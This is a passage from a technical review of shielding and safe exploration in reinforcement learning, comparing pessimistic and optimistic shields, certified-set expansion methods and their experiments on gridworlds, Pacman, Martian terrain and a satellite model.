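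- In a gridworld of 15 by 15 cells, moves go wrong with probability 0.1. The agent must avoid bombs with a probability of at least 0.5. In the other variant, an agent that hits a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more, with a probability of at least 0.99.
- In Pacman, the agent may meet the ghost with a probability of at most 0.05. In the slippery variant, where Pacman's own moves can also go wrong, the limit is 0.5.

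They compared four shields. One used the true model, and one used point estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The other two used uncertainty sets, one with a known graph and the other with only a known minimum probability. The learned shields had from 10 to 20,000 samples per pair. At 20,000 samples per pair, the gridworld, with 225 cells and five actions, would take 22.5 million samples.

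With few samples, the robust method sometimes produced no usable shield. In slippery Pacman, the uncertainty sets were so wide that no policy met the risk bound in the worst case. When the graph was unknown, the method also needed a minimum number of samples per pair to establish which transitions exist. A learner that had to start acting with no data could therefore have no permitted policy, even though a safe one exists.

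Once the agents had robust shields, they met the required safety probabilities in the tests, usually by a wide margin when samples were few. Their rewards were low at first but rose with the number of samples and came close to the rewards under the true-model shield.

Agents using point estimates often earned high rewards even with little data, but they frequently broke the safety requirement when samples were small or moderate. In the grid, for example, there is a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, that the wind never appears in ten samples of (a2, down). A shield based on point estimates then treats that move as free of risk and allows the agent to go up from b2, an action with a true risk of 0.1.

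These tests are a weak check on the stricter safety bounds. Each configuration had three random seeds, and the safety figures come from 15 evaluation episodes. An agent with a 0.1 risk of meeting the ghost, twice the Pacman limit, would avoid it in all 15 episodes about one time in five. So the evidence that the robust shields stay within the limit comes mostly from the proof. The experiments are more informative about reward, and show that far less data can suffice than Theorem 4 suggests.

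### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded data, so a log of earlier runs can take the place of a simulator. Galesloot and colleagues add their threshold shield to two offline algorithms for safe policy improvement. These algorithms look for a policy that, with high probability, performs at least about as well as the baseline policy that produced the data. Although the method is called safe, the baseline may be dangerous.

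The experiments included 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks, the largest a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. With small datasets, the shielded algorithms did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded algorithms performed similarly, so the shield did not keep the agents from near-optimal policies in these benchmarks.

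In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, the shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but also failed to reach the goal, as one would expect from a pessimistic shield with wide intervals. If no action in a state met the threshold, the implementation allowed the action closest to it and others of similar risk, so the agent could always move. The theorem that every allowed action meets the threshold does not cover these states, because it assumes that each state has at least one action that does.

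A larger dataset sometimes made the shielded baseline policy perform worse. The extra data narrowed the intervals, so more actions met the fixed threshold, and the baseline, which chose partly at random, took more bad ones. Whether a more permissive shield helps therefore depends on how well the agent chooses among the extra actions.

Learning from a log creates no new danger, but collecting the log can be dangerous. In these experiments, the baseline policy ran in the true MDP without a shield. In three of the benchmarks it was an equal mixture of a heuristic and uniformly random choice, and in the fourth it was 95% random. With four actions, an equal mixture takes each action at least 12.5% of the time. Because these policies are so random, a growing dataset will eventually contain many samples of every pair that the agent can reach, but a careful operator would run a dangerous system very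 differently.

Logs from careful operation would have the opposite problem. If the operators of the grid always stayed in the bottom row, their records could contain millions of steps and still no data on the wind. A shield computed from those records would be the same one that the compliant learner is stuck with. A log can therefore replace a simulator only if earlier runs included the risky actions that the shield must allow or block, or if the risks of those actions can be inferred from similar situations.

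### Continuous states and finer partitions

Sampling every pair is impossible when the state is continuous, such as a position or speed. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) first learn how the system moves from one step to the next, using a neural network combined with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also gives an error bound. This lets them draw conclusions about points they have not sampled, assuming the dynamics are smooth and the noise is bounded. They then divide the state space into regions and treat each region as one state of an interval MDP.

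The interval for a transition between two regions has to cover the random noise, the error of the learned dynamics and the differences between points in the same region. More data reduces only the learning error, and reducing the differences within regions requires a finer partition. Reed and Lahijanian note in a remark that as the regions shrink, the intervals approach the true probabilities and the shield becomes less conservative, but the number of regions grows exponentially. They do not run a series of refinements, so their experiments do not measure how fast the shield improves.

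Their shield also converges to a different limit from a threshold or risk-budget shield. The algorithm removes actions until even the most dangerous policy that remains has a worst-case risk below the threshold, wherever possible. In the grid, it would block the move up from b1 even with exact probabilities, because of the risk from endlessly repeated trips.

In a two-dimensional test system, the method used 1,000 data points for each control mode. Reed and Lahijanian then simulated a million random starting points for 1,000 steps each, and no shielded run violated the specification. They also ran a harder test on an Earth-observing satellite, using six numbers to describe its power supply, reaction wheels and orientation. The data came from Basilisk, a detailed spaceflight simulator, with 125,000 one-minute samples for each operating mode. Collecting these samples in orbit would take almost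 three months per mode. In the tests, every satellite that acted at random without a shield failed.

The partition had 51,450 regions, and building the interval MDP took 17 hours. When the satellite was required to stay safe for the next two steps, the shield could guarantee safety in 59.6% of the regions, while in 20.4% no action had a guarantee. All 1,000 shielded satellites survived ten orbits under a random policy. But when the requirement was to stay safe forever, the algorithm found no safe action at all. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the six numbers leave out relevant information, such as the direction the wheels turn. If so, more samples of the same six numbers would not solve the problem, because the shield still could not distinguish between states that differ in their true risk.

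## The case for never leaving the certified region

A learner without a simulator or a suitable log has to collect its data in the real environment, where a failure does harm. Work on safe exploration often starts from systems that a single mistake can destroy, such as a helicopter or a Mars rover. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) compares the learner to a tightrope walker who practises a few feet above the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. On this view, the learner should take an action only after it has proved from its data and prior knowledge that the action is safe.

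The proof has to cover the whole run, because small risks add up, as they did on the repeated trips into the top row of the grid. Roderick and colleagues therefore bound the probability that the learner ever takes a dangerous action, however long it runs.

Never leaving the certified region also changes what the learner should converge to. Some safe states may be impossible to prove safe without risking a violation, so the learner has to leave them out. Its target is then the largest set of states it can prove safe from where it starts. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes this set as the most that any algorithm could classify as safe without visiting an unsafe state.

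The set can grow beyond the pairs the learner has already tried only if data on one pair carry information about another. Suppose the grid had a fenced yard off its bottom row, with no pit nearby, and the learner knew the wind there was the same as in the top row. If the wind again blew in a tenth of the samples, about 190 moves in the yard would let a pessimistic shield with θ = 0.05 certify the move up from b1, even though the learner had never visited the top row. Without such a link, the learner stays in the bottom row.

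### Being able to return

Most theories of exploration assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The learner can then try everything, because no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems would break long before they had explored much. They define safety as the ability to return. A policy is safe at level 0.98, for example, if an agent recalled at a random time gets back to its home state with probability at least 0.98, given the learner's beliefs about the environment.

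The definition requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the models the learner considers possible. Having a different way back in each model is not enough. In one example, the learner considers two maps equally likely, and the way back from a certain state is different on each, so the agent wouldn't know which route to take.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case. Their algorithm instead imposes a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It plans with the average of the possible models and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition. Every policy it accepts is safe, but it may reject some safe policies.

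In another of their examples, which concerns shields directly, two policies begin with the same action in the same state. One is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state with no exit, so the action itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Later methods avoid this problem by requiring that return be certain. A set of states or state-action pairs is then enough to define what the agent may do, as with absolute safety.

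Moldovan and Abbeel tested their algorithm on a height map of a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. It could also measure the heights of squares from a distance, before entering them. The table shows how much 15,000 steps reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as a drop in entropy.

| Required safety level | Drop in entropy |
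|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so on this map some caution helped exploration as well as safety. But at a setting of 1, which required the rover to be certain of returning, it could not explore at all.

### How the certified set grows

Turchetta and colleagues describe how the certified set grows as a repeated operation on sets of states. Their MDP is finite and deterministic, and the learner knows its transitions but not which states are bad. Each state s has a safety value g(s), and the state is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The learner can take a noisy measurement of g in any state it visits. The measurement also gives information about other states, because g is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L, so its values in two states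 differ by at most L times the distance between them.

Suppose the learner measures a safety value of 0.9 in some cell, the constant is 0.2 per cell and the threshold is 0.5. The value is then at least 0.7 one step away and at least 0.5 two steps away, which just meets the threshold. Three steps away, it could be as low as 0.3. The learner can therefore count every cell up to two steps away as safe without visiting it.

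If the measurement is noisy, the learner uses a lower confidence bound instead. With a bound of 0.85, it can guarantee only 0.45 two steps away, so the inference reaches just one cell.

Each round of the algorithm, called SafeMDP, has four steps:

1. Infer which states have a safe value. A state s passes if l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ in the current certified set, where l is the lower confidence bound and d is the distance.
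2. Of these, keep the states from which the agent can return to the certified set, passing only through states that passed the first step.
3. Of these, keep the states that the agent can reach from the certified set in one move, and add them to the set.
4. Go to a certified state where a new measurement might allow the set to grow, measure g there, and start again.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a straight corridor with cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the value in cell 0 is 0.9. Cells 1 and 2 both pass the first step, but only cell 1 is one move away, so cell 2 is added to the set in the next round. If the agent then measures 0.8 in cell 2, cell 3 must have a value of at least 0.6 and can be added. Cell 4 may have only 0.4, so the agent can't add it without a measurement from a closer cell. Cell 1 would fail the second step despite its good value if it lay at the bottom of a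 ledge that the agent could not climb.

The return test makes the target smaller than W, the set from which the agent can stay safe forever. A flat valley with no way out belongs to W, because the agent could stay there safely, but a learner that must be able to return never enters it. Roderick and colleagues impose the same requirement because an agent might get stuck in such a valley with little reward.

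In the fourth step, SafeMDP's candidates are the certified states whose highest plausible value would certify a new state. It moves to the candidate with the widest confidence interval, taking the shortest path through states it has classified as safe. It stops when no candidate has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

### The closure theorem

To say what the algorithm should find, Turchetta and colleagues define the same operation for a learner that knows g up to the accuracy ε on a set S:

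safe(S) = S ∪ { s : g(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) > h for some s′ in S }

return(S) = the states from which some sequence of actions leads into S without leaving safe(S)

reach(S) = S ∪ { states that one action leads to from S }

expand(S) = safe(S) ∩ return(S) ∩ reach(S)

Applying this operation to an initial set S₀ until the set stops changing gives the closure C_ε(S₀). With ε = 0, the closure is the set that perfect measurements would certify.

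Their Theorem 1 makes these assumptions:

- The MDP is finite and deterministic, and the learner knows its transitions.
- The safety function g is Lipschitz continuous with the constant L.
- The squared norm of g is at most B. This norm measures how rough g is relative to a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the values in any two states are related.
- The measurement noise has mean zero given everything that came before, and its size is at most σ.
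- The set S₀ is not empty, all its states are safe, and the agent can get from any of them to any other without leaving S₀.

The learner models g as a Gaussian process, which uses the kernel to predict a mean and a standard deviation for every state. Its confidence interval extends √βₜ standard deviations to each side of the mean after t measurements, where

βₜ = 2B + 300 · Iₜ · log³(t/δ)

and Iₜ is the most information that t measurements can provide about g.

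The theorem has two conclusions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent ever visits is safe. And with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified set Ŝ satisfies

C_ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝ ⊆ C₀(S₀)

after at most t* measurements, where t* is the smallest integer t for which

t / (βₜ · Iₜ) ≥ 8 · |C₀(S₀)| / (ε² · log(1 + σ⁻²))

The learner therefore certifies everything provable with accuracy ε and nothing that perfect measurements would leave out. Because there are finitely many states and the inequality in safe(S) is strict, the closures for accuracy ε and for perfect measurements are equal once ε is small enough. The learner then certifies exactly C₀(S₀) after finitely many measurements, so it converges to this closure rather than to the true-model shield. It has no way to compute beforehand how small ε must be.

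The simulated rover test used height data from the same Martian location as Moldovan and Abbeel's, but covered only 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could not climb slopes above 30 degrees, and the algorithm used a more cautious limit of 25. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. A version that measured the most uncertain certified state, whether or not this could enlarge the certified set, was also safe but explored only a small part of the area. A version without the return test soon reached a state from which it had no safe move.

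These results do not test the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues fixed βₜ at 2, which gives intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations. If the Gaussian model is right, the lower bound for any single state is too high about 8% of the time. With δ = 0.05, the theorem would require intervals of about 490 standard deviations after 525 measurements, even if Iₜ were only 1. A rover that used them would hardly leave its starting area. Turchetta and colleagues say they chose their setting to aim for safety in each round rather than over the whole run.

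### When the transitions are unknown

SafeMDP needs to know where each action leads. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* drops this assumption and applies Lipschitz continuity to the transitions themselves. Similar actions in similar states must lead to similar results:

d(f(s, a), f(s′, a′)) ≤ Lₛ · d(s, s′) + Lₐ · d(a, a′)

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows s under action a, and the learner knows both constants. If a jump of length 1 took a robot from position 2 to position 3 and Lₛ is 1.4, the same jump from position 2.5 must end within 0.7 of position 3. Every earlier jump gives such a range, and the true landing place lies where all the ranges overlap. If the whole overlap lies inside the safe set, the learner can certify the jump.

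This guarantee involves no probability. If the constants are right, everything the learner certifies is safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover how far the certified set grows. In a simulation of a robot on hilly ground, the largest safe set stretched from −6.6 to 6.6, and none of the tested methods certified all of it within 600 actions.

One method chose the actions expected to produce the most immediate growth in the safe set. It extended the set to −6.2 on the left but only to 1.7 on the right. From the 220th of its 2,000 actions onward, it stayed close to the left edge, where the coarse sampling of positions made further growth impossible. A method that chose actions by how much they would reduce uncertainty about all pairs did best. A cautious learner can therefore fall short of its closure because it collects data in the wrong place.

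Roderick and colleagues allow transitions that are both unknown and random. Their learner starts with a list of analogies. For two pairs (s, a) and (u, b), an analogy matches each possible next state s′ of the first with a counterpart α(s′) of the second, and gives a bound Δ on how much their probabilities differ:

Σ | p(s′ | s, a) − p(α(s′) | u, b) | ≤ Δ

Each position on the tightrope walker's practice rope corresponds to the same position on the high rope. If the two ropes behave identically, Δ is 0, and everything the walker learns on the practice rope also applies on the high one.

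The learner knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but not which ones lead to a state where only dangerous actions remain. It also needs a safe starting set in which it can move freely, and it must know p_min, the minimum probability of any possible transition. The learner must be able to travel between any two states of a safe set in a reasonable number of steps.

The strongest assumption concerns safe actions that the learner has not yet certified. From any such action in a state of a safe set that contains the starting set, there must be a path back to the set on which every state-action pair outside the set has an analogue inside it, with Δ at most p_min/4. A pair and its analogue must then have matching supports, because a transition possible for only one of them would make a difference of at least p_min. Absolute safety depends only on the supports, so the learner can certify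 the whole path from data it collects inside the set.

Under these assumptions, Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never takes a dangerous action and its expected future reward is more than ε below that of the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. That number is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/p_min and a few similar quantities. The best safe policy here is the best among those that can always return to the starting set.

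The argument depends heavily on the assumption about return paths, which ensures that the learner can always expand a safe set that is smaller than the full one. Roderick and colleagues concede that the assumption may seem stringent, but argue that a guarantee of near-optimal reward requires it. The best safe policy might pass through any part of the safe region, so the learner must be able to certify any part.

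But the learner does not have to certify every part. It computes the policy that would be best under the most favourable model consistent with its data, then extends the certified set only where that policy would go. This approach is designed to achieve only equal best return, the weakest of the convergence criteria, so the learned shield may stay smaller than the true-model shield forever.

In a grid world with five islands surrounded by dangerous cells, neither this algorithm nor the other safe methods reached a dangerous state. Three standard exploration methods, which used the same analogies but ignored safety, reached an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 dangerous states. Roderick and colleagues, who knew of no earlier algorithm with both guarantees, adapted the other safe methods for the comparison.

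### Cheaper estimates and random movement

A Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate, because the computation per update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace it with a weighted average of all measurements within a distance λ, so the computation per update stays constant. They keep the known deterministic transitions and the expansion steps of SafeMDP, and assume that the safety and reward functions are Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L.

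Averaging introduces an error that more data cannot remove. The confidence interval extends at least Lλ to each side of the average, because the average includes measurements from places where the true value may differ. In the corridor with L = 0.2, a λ of one cell and an average of 0.9, the lower bound stays below 0.7. The learner certified a cell two steps away from an exact measurement, but it could never do so from this average. A smaller λ reduces the error but leaves fewer measurements for each average.

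Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and that after a finite exploration phase its policy is near-optimal within the safe space. The loss in discounted return is at most 2b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and b is a chosen accuracy that must be larger than Lλ. In their experiments L was 0.08, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99, so the bound is above 16, compared with a maximum possible discounted return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

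On Martian terrain, the method reportedly certified 1,979 states with no violation, while SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, certified 674 with one violation. Exploration took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. But the count of 1,979 can't be right for the grid described, which has only 1,600 cells (40 by 40), about a sixth of them unsafe. The claim that the method certifies nearly three times as many states is therefore doubtful until somebody explains the discrepancy.

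*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) returns to Gaussian processes and extends the expansion steps to random movement with known probabilities, such as a rover that sometimes skids. A single safe path back is no longer enough, because the agent may slip off it. The return test keeps a state only if some action has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the certified set and no chance of taking it out of the candidate states. The algorithm repeats this test on the remaining states until it removes no more. The arrival test accepts a new state only if every possible outcome of the action that leads there passes the return test.

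On the grid, with the bottom row as the certified set, the return test removes a2 and then a1, as the computation of W did. The test therefore rules out moving up from b1, as absolute safety does, however accurate the learner's model of the wind is.

If the confidence bounds hold, the agent stays safe and always has a way back. Shinde and colleagues weaken this guarantee in some variants. For continuous states, they drop the return test, so the agent stays out of unsafe states but may get stuck. They also propose gradually narrowing the confidence intervals, down to a set minimum, when the agent finds nothing new to certify. This departs from the original rule because the certified region then grows by requiring less evidence.

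| Method | Transitions | Link between pairs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | known, deterministic | smooth safety function | safety and the full closure, with high probability |
| *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* | unknown, deterministic | Lipschitz transitions | safety with certainty |
| Roderick and colleagues | unknown, random | analogies | safety and near-optimal reward, with high probability |
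| Murali and colleagues | known, deterministic | Lipschitz safety and reward functions | safety and near-optimal reward, with high probability |
| Shinde and colleagues | known, random | smooth safety function | safety and return, with high probability (finite case) |

### If the assumed constant is wrong

All of these proofs depend on an assumption that the learner is given at the start and cannot fully check. If the true constant in the corridor is 0.3 instead of 0.2, a cell two steps from the measured 0.9 may have a value of only 0.3. The learner would certify that cell and walk into danger, because its proof is valid but the assumption is false. Measurements inside the certified region may give no warning, since values can change slowly there and drop sharply just outside it.

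Turchetta and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without prior knowledge of the safety function, no method can ensure that every state it visits is safe. This is a good answer to anyone who wants the same guarantee without such an assumption, but it doesn't help an engineer choose a constant.

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* offers a more practical reply, because its constants only have to be upper bounds. If a value is too high, exploration is slower but the proof still holds. In the hilly simulation, the ground gets steeper without limit, so no constant is valid everywhere. But the chosen value of 1.4 is valid up to a distance of about 7.5 from the centre, which covers the whole safe set.

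The learner could also estimate the constants while learning, but the same paper acknowledges that this would lose the deterministic guarantee. Murali and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant is at least easier to estimate from data than the norm bound that Gaussian-process methods need. But exact measurements can only show that the constant is at least as large as the steepest change found so far. An estimate without a safety factor is therefore likely to be too low, which is more dangerous than too high. In their Martian experiment, Murali and colleagues used the same constant as in their artificial grid and report no check that the terrain satisfies it.

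Gaussian-process methods have the same difficulty with kernel settings. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune theirs to get both safety and satisfactory exploration at the resolution of their map. Shinde and colleagues warn that a learner that certifies states directly from the Gaussian process needs settings under which distant, unexplored states count as unsafe.

Besides slowing the learner, a generous constant changes the closure itself. In the corridor, a constant of 0.4 lets the learner certify one cell beyond the cell measured at 0.9 instead of two, and anything above 0.4 lets it certify none. If the starting set is that single measured cell, a learner with a constant above 0.4 never leaves it, however many measurements it takes. The limit of a cautious learner therefore depends on the designer's assumptions as well as on the environment.

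## The case for exploring beyond the shield

A learner that never leaves its certified region can get stuck, as in the corridor and the grid, because it collects data only on actions it has already certified. The alternative is to let the learner take some uncertified actions and accept that some will end in a violation.

Brorholt and colleagues take this view for a learner that knows the graph but not the probabilities. They write that the online loop need not reach the best possible shield, though one might expect it to after enough episodes, and that they saw it fail in practice. A pessimistic shield blocks an action when plenty of data show it to be risky, but also when there are too few data to judge. Trying the action would be useful only in the second case, but the shield's output to the agent is the same in both.

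In their setting, the agent starts every episode in the same state and has to move from there to wherever it needs data, whereas a suitable simulator would let it sample any pair directly. They want a final policy that is safe enough and earns a high reward, with few violations during training, but they point out that these goals conflict. A learner that takes fewer risks in training may never discover a faster or safer route.

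### A threshold shield with a fallback

Their shield is a threshold shield that counts only violations within the next h steps. By default, θ is 0.05 and the lookahead h is 100 steps. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows every action whose safety probability is within κ = 0.01 of the highest, a fallback like that of Galesloot and colleagues.

This fallback can favour familiar actions over safe ones. Suppose a state has two actions, A and B. The agent has taken A so often that its worst-case risk, 0.09, is close to its true risk of 0.08. B has a true risk of only 0.03, but the agent has rarely tried it, so its worst-case risk is 0.4. Both worst-case risks exceed the threshold of 0.05, so the fallback allows only A, even though A is more dangerous.

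Without any data, the fallback blocks very little. In cell a2 of the grid, moving right is certain to lead into the pit, which is clear from the graph alone. But without data on the wind, moving down has a worst-case risk of almost 1. The two risks differ by less than 0.01, so the shield allows both moves.

### Three ways to estimate the model

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators:

- The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimator gives a single number for each transition. With their settings, it acts as if the agent had already seen every possible next state of a pair nine times.
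- The PAC (probably approximately correct) estimator uses Hoeffding intervals with a total error chance of 0.1. It is the only one of the three with a statistical guarantee from finite data.
- The LUI (linearly updating intervals) estimator, their default, starts with a prior interval for each transition and moves its ends towards the observed frequency. The prior counts for ten observations if the data agree with the current intervals and for five if they don't, so the estimate adapts faster after a surprise.

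An LUI interval can also widen when new data contradict it, so an action the shield has certified can lose its certificate. This cannot happen in the methods whose certified sets only grow.

The table shows the three estimators applied to the move up from b1, assuming that the wind blows in exactly a tenth of the samples and that the LUI prior covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. It gives the number of visits that (a1, down) and (a2, down) each need before the shield allows the move.

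| Estimator | Estimate before any data | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | wind 0.5 | 41 |
| LUI, worst case | wind almost 1 | 63 |
| PAC, worst case | wind almost 1 | 187 |

None of the three lets a compliant learner make those visits. Even the MAP estimator, which uses no interval, starts with a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the move up and blocks it. The learner gets stuck because an interval or a prior makes its initial estimate too cautious.

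### Random steps outside the allowed set

Brorholt and colleagues' agent takes random actions at a rate of 0.05 per step, drawing them from all actions rather than only those the shield allows.

Drawing only from allowed actions can fail even when the agent has several routes open at first. For example, suppose two routes each have a true risk of 0.02. At the start, both have a worst-case risk near 1, so the fallback allows both. The agent happens to find a reward on the northern route and returns to it often. After enough visits, that route's worst-case risk drops below 0.05 and the shield certifies it.

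The fallback no longer applies, because the northern route now meets the threshold. The southern route has had only a few visits, and if its worst-case risk is still 0.3, the shield blocks it. A compliant learner then never tries the southern route again, even if its reward is ten times the northern route's. An agent that chooses at random between the two routes 5% of the time still takes the southern one in 2.5% of its choices, so it keeps collecting data on that route.

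These random steps also restore convergence. At a constant exploration rate, every sequence of actions has at least some fixed probability of occurring in an episode, whatever the shield blocks. The agent therefore visits every pair it can reach within an episode infinitely often, and all three estimators converge to the true probabilities on those pairs. The shield eventually makes the right decision on each of them, except possibly where a risk lies exactly on the boundary of a rule. This can take very long for pairs that the agent can reach only by taking several blocked actions in a row.

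But by the same argument, the agent also enters every bad state it can reach within an episode infinitely often, however accurate its shield has become. Lowering the exploration rate over time would make violations rarer, but if the rate falls too fast, the agent stops visiting blocked pairs before it has enough data on them.

### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five environments and repeated each run 100 times. Starting from the default, they changed the estimator, the exploration rule, the interval between updates or the lookahead. They also trained two agents for comparison, one without a shield and one with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

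| Environment | States | Task and danger |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | keep a vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | walk around a predator to a goal; the agent slips towards it more often when close |
| Sinkholes | 400 | reach one of several goals without falling into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | choose between a safe road and a riskier one that pays more |
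| Gravity | 2,000 | visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it |

In antlion and gravity, the agent that explored only among allowed actions missed better routes. It stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one admissible route, as in the two-route example. In some other environments, the exploration rule made no significant difference to the reward because the first route was good enough. The value of exploring beyond the shield therefore depends on how much better the undiscovered routes are, which a learner can't determine in advance.

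Off-shield steps did not make the agent explore widely. In a 10,000-episode run in antlion, the agents with interval estimates found the goal but kept to narrow paths, while the agents with the true-model shield and with no shield explored more freely around their paths. The agent with the MAP estimator almost never left the area around its start. A random step takes the agent only one action away from its usual path, and the shield almost always applies again on the next step.

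The model estimates followed the same pattern. Brorholt and colleagues measured their average distance from the true probabilities over all pairs, and most of the improvement came with the first update, after 1,000 episodes. The average barely changed afterwards because the agent collected data mainly on transitions it already used. They do not regard this as a failure, because learning about pairs that a good policy rarely visits means taking risks for little benefit. That is reasonable if the aim is a good policy, but the experiments therefore give no evidence that the learned shield converges to the true-model shield in every state.

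In gravity, the agent with the default learned shield earned less than half as much as the agent with the true-model shield and was hardly any safer. Its final policy violated safety in about 4% of episodes, compared with 4.5% for the agent with the true-model shield. The unshielded agent earned more than either, at 30.35, but violated safety in 99.2% of episodes.

Aircraft is the environment where pessimistic shields did not always lead to safer policies than optimistic ones. The default agent earned slightly more reward than the agent with the true-model shield because it behaved a little more dangerously. The opponent moves at random, so the intervals narrow slowly and the shield mostly uses its fallback. The agent finds an imperfect route early and visits it often, which makes that route look safer than the alternatives, and the shield then keeps the agent on it. The agent's final policy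 had a violation probability of 8.3%, well above the 5% threshold that the shield applies to single actions.

The number of episodes between updates also mattered. The table gives the final policy's reward, with the policy's probability of a violation in brackets, for each interval.

| Environment | 250 episodes | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
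| Aircraft | 14.94 (12.9%) | 14.99 (10.5%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 14.81 (7.8%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |
| Antlion | −10.74 (9.7%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 6.17 (3.7%) | 6.06 (4.0%) |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 (5.4%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 57.93 (3.6%) |
| Gravity | −2.32 (0.0%) | 2.95 (1.9%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 11.02 (3.5%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Surprisingly, shields that used new data sooner did worse in antlion and gravity, and in aircraft frequent updates made the final policy more dangerous. A likely reason is that the first shield, which has no data, relies on its fallback and blocks little. A later first update gives the agent more time to explore before the shield confines it to known routes. But in sinkholes, frequent updates gave the highest rewards, and Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best in every environment.

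The lookahead changes which shield the learner should converge to. In crossroads, the agent follows its chosen road for 100 steps, and much of the danger comes late. Agents with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer took the riskier road, with a reward of 9.57 and a violation in 40.1% of episodes, while those with 100 steps or more took the safe road, with a reward of 5.12. More data would not make a 75-step shield block the riskier road. In gravity, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps lowered the violation probability from 47.1% to 1.5%, and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

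### Optimistic shields

An optimistic shield lets a learner collect missing data without taking blocked actions. In the experiments, optimistic shields allowed almost every action at the start and blocked an action only once the data suggested it was too risky. As long as the intervals contain the true probabilities, such a shield never blocks an action whose true risk meets the threshold, so a lack of data cannot keep a learner that obeys the shield from trying these actions.

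In a state where some action truly meets the threshold, an optimistic shield errs only by allowing actions that the true-model shield blocks. To correct such an error, the agent must take the action, or actions that follow it, often enough to establish that it is too dangerous. In the grid with θ = 0.05, the shield at first allows the move up from b2, which has a true risk of 0.1. With the same Hoeffding intervals as before, the agent would need about 1,140 moves down from a2 to establish that moving down is too risky, and about 114 of them would end in the pit.

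The shield would still allow the move up from b2, because moving left from a2 might be a safe way out. Ruling this out would take roughly another thousand moves. The agent would therefore fall into the pit more than 200 times before the shield blocked any action at b2.

Actions just above the threshold take the most trials and falls to rule out. If an action led straight into the pit half the time, about 15 trials and seven or eight falls would be enough. Knowledge of the graph also helps, because it lets the optimistic shield block, before the agent has tried them, the moves from a2 and b3 that lead straight into the pit.

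If the learner keeps trying every allowed action, and the least risky actions in states where none meets the threshold, it eventually corrects all these errors in the states it can still reach. It then stops taking the wrongly allowed actions, and the remaining violations come from risks that the true-model shield also accepts. This is an advantage over random steps outside a pessimistic shield, which keep causing avoidable violations as long as the exploration rate stays constant.

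But an agent that mainly seeks reward may stop trying some actions long before the shield has enough data on them. If there is nothing to gain in the top row, the agent has little reason to go up from b2, and the shield may still allow that move when training ends. This does no harm while the policy stays the same, but it would become dangerous if an engineer used the finished shield for an agent with a different task.

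### An earlier loop with an unknown graph

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) deals with this problem by treating untried actions differently during and after training. The learner does not know the graph. The agent explores, and an automata-learning algorithm turns the recorded runs into an MDP that describes only what matters for safety. The method computes a shield from this MDP. The agent then explores only among the actions the shield allows and collects the runs for the next model.

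During training, the method models an untried action as a self-loop, a transition that leaves the agent where it is. A self-loop never leads to a bad state, so the shield allows the action. For the final shield, the method instead models every untried action as leading to a state that counts as a violation, so the shield blocks it.

In the grid, this learner has no graph, so it can discover that moving up from b3 leads to the pit only by making that move and falling in. The final shield would then block that move, as well as any action the agent had never tried.

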